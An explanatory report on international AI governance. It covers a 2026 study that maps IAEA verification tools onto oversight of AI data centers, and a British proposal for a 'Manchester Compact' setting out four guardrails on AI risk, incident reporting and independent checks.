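As of early December 2026, no international agreement appears to require monitoring equipment in AI data centers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. One was the itemized list of nuclear material that every inspected plant must submit. A data center could submit a similar list of its chips, memory and network hardware, but Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec rates voluntary reports by developers as more feasible, and a public database of news, patents and chip shipments as most feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.

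In the newest proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes.

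The third guardrail could eventually lead to inspections of data centers, but the announcement does not mention meters, network taps or any other monitoring equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement also mentions a British bill that would make data centers follow cybersecurity rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours.
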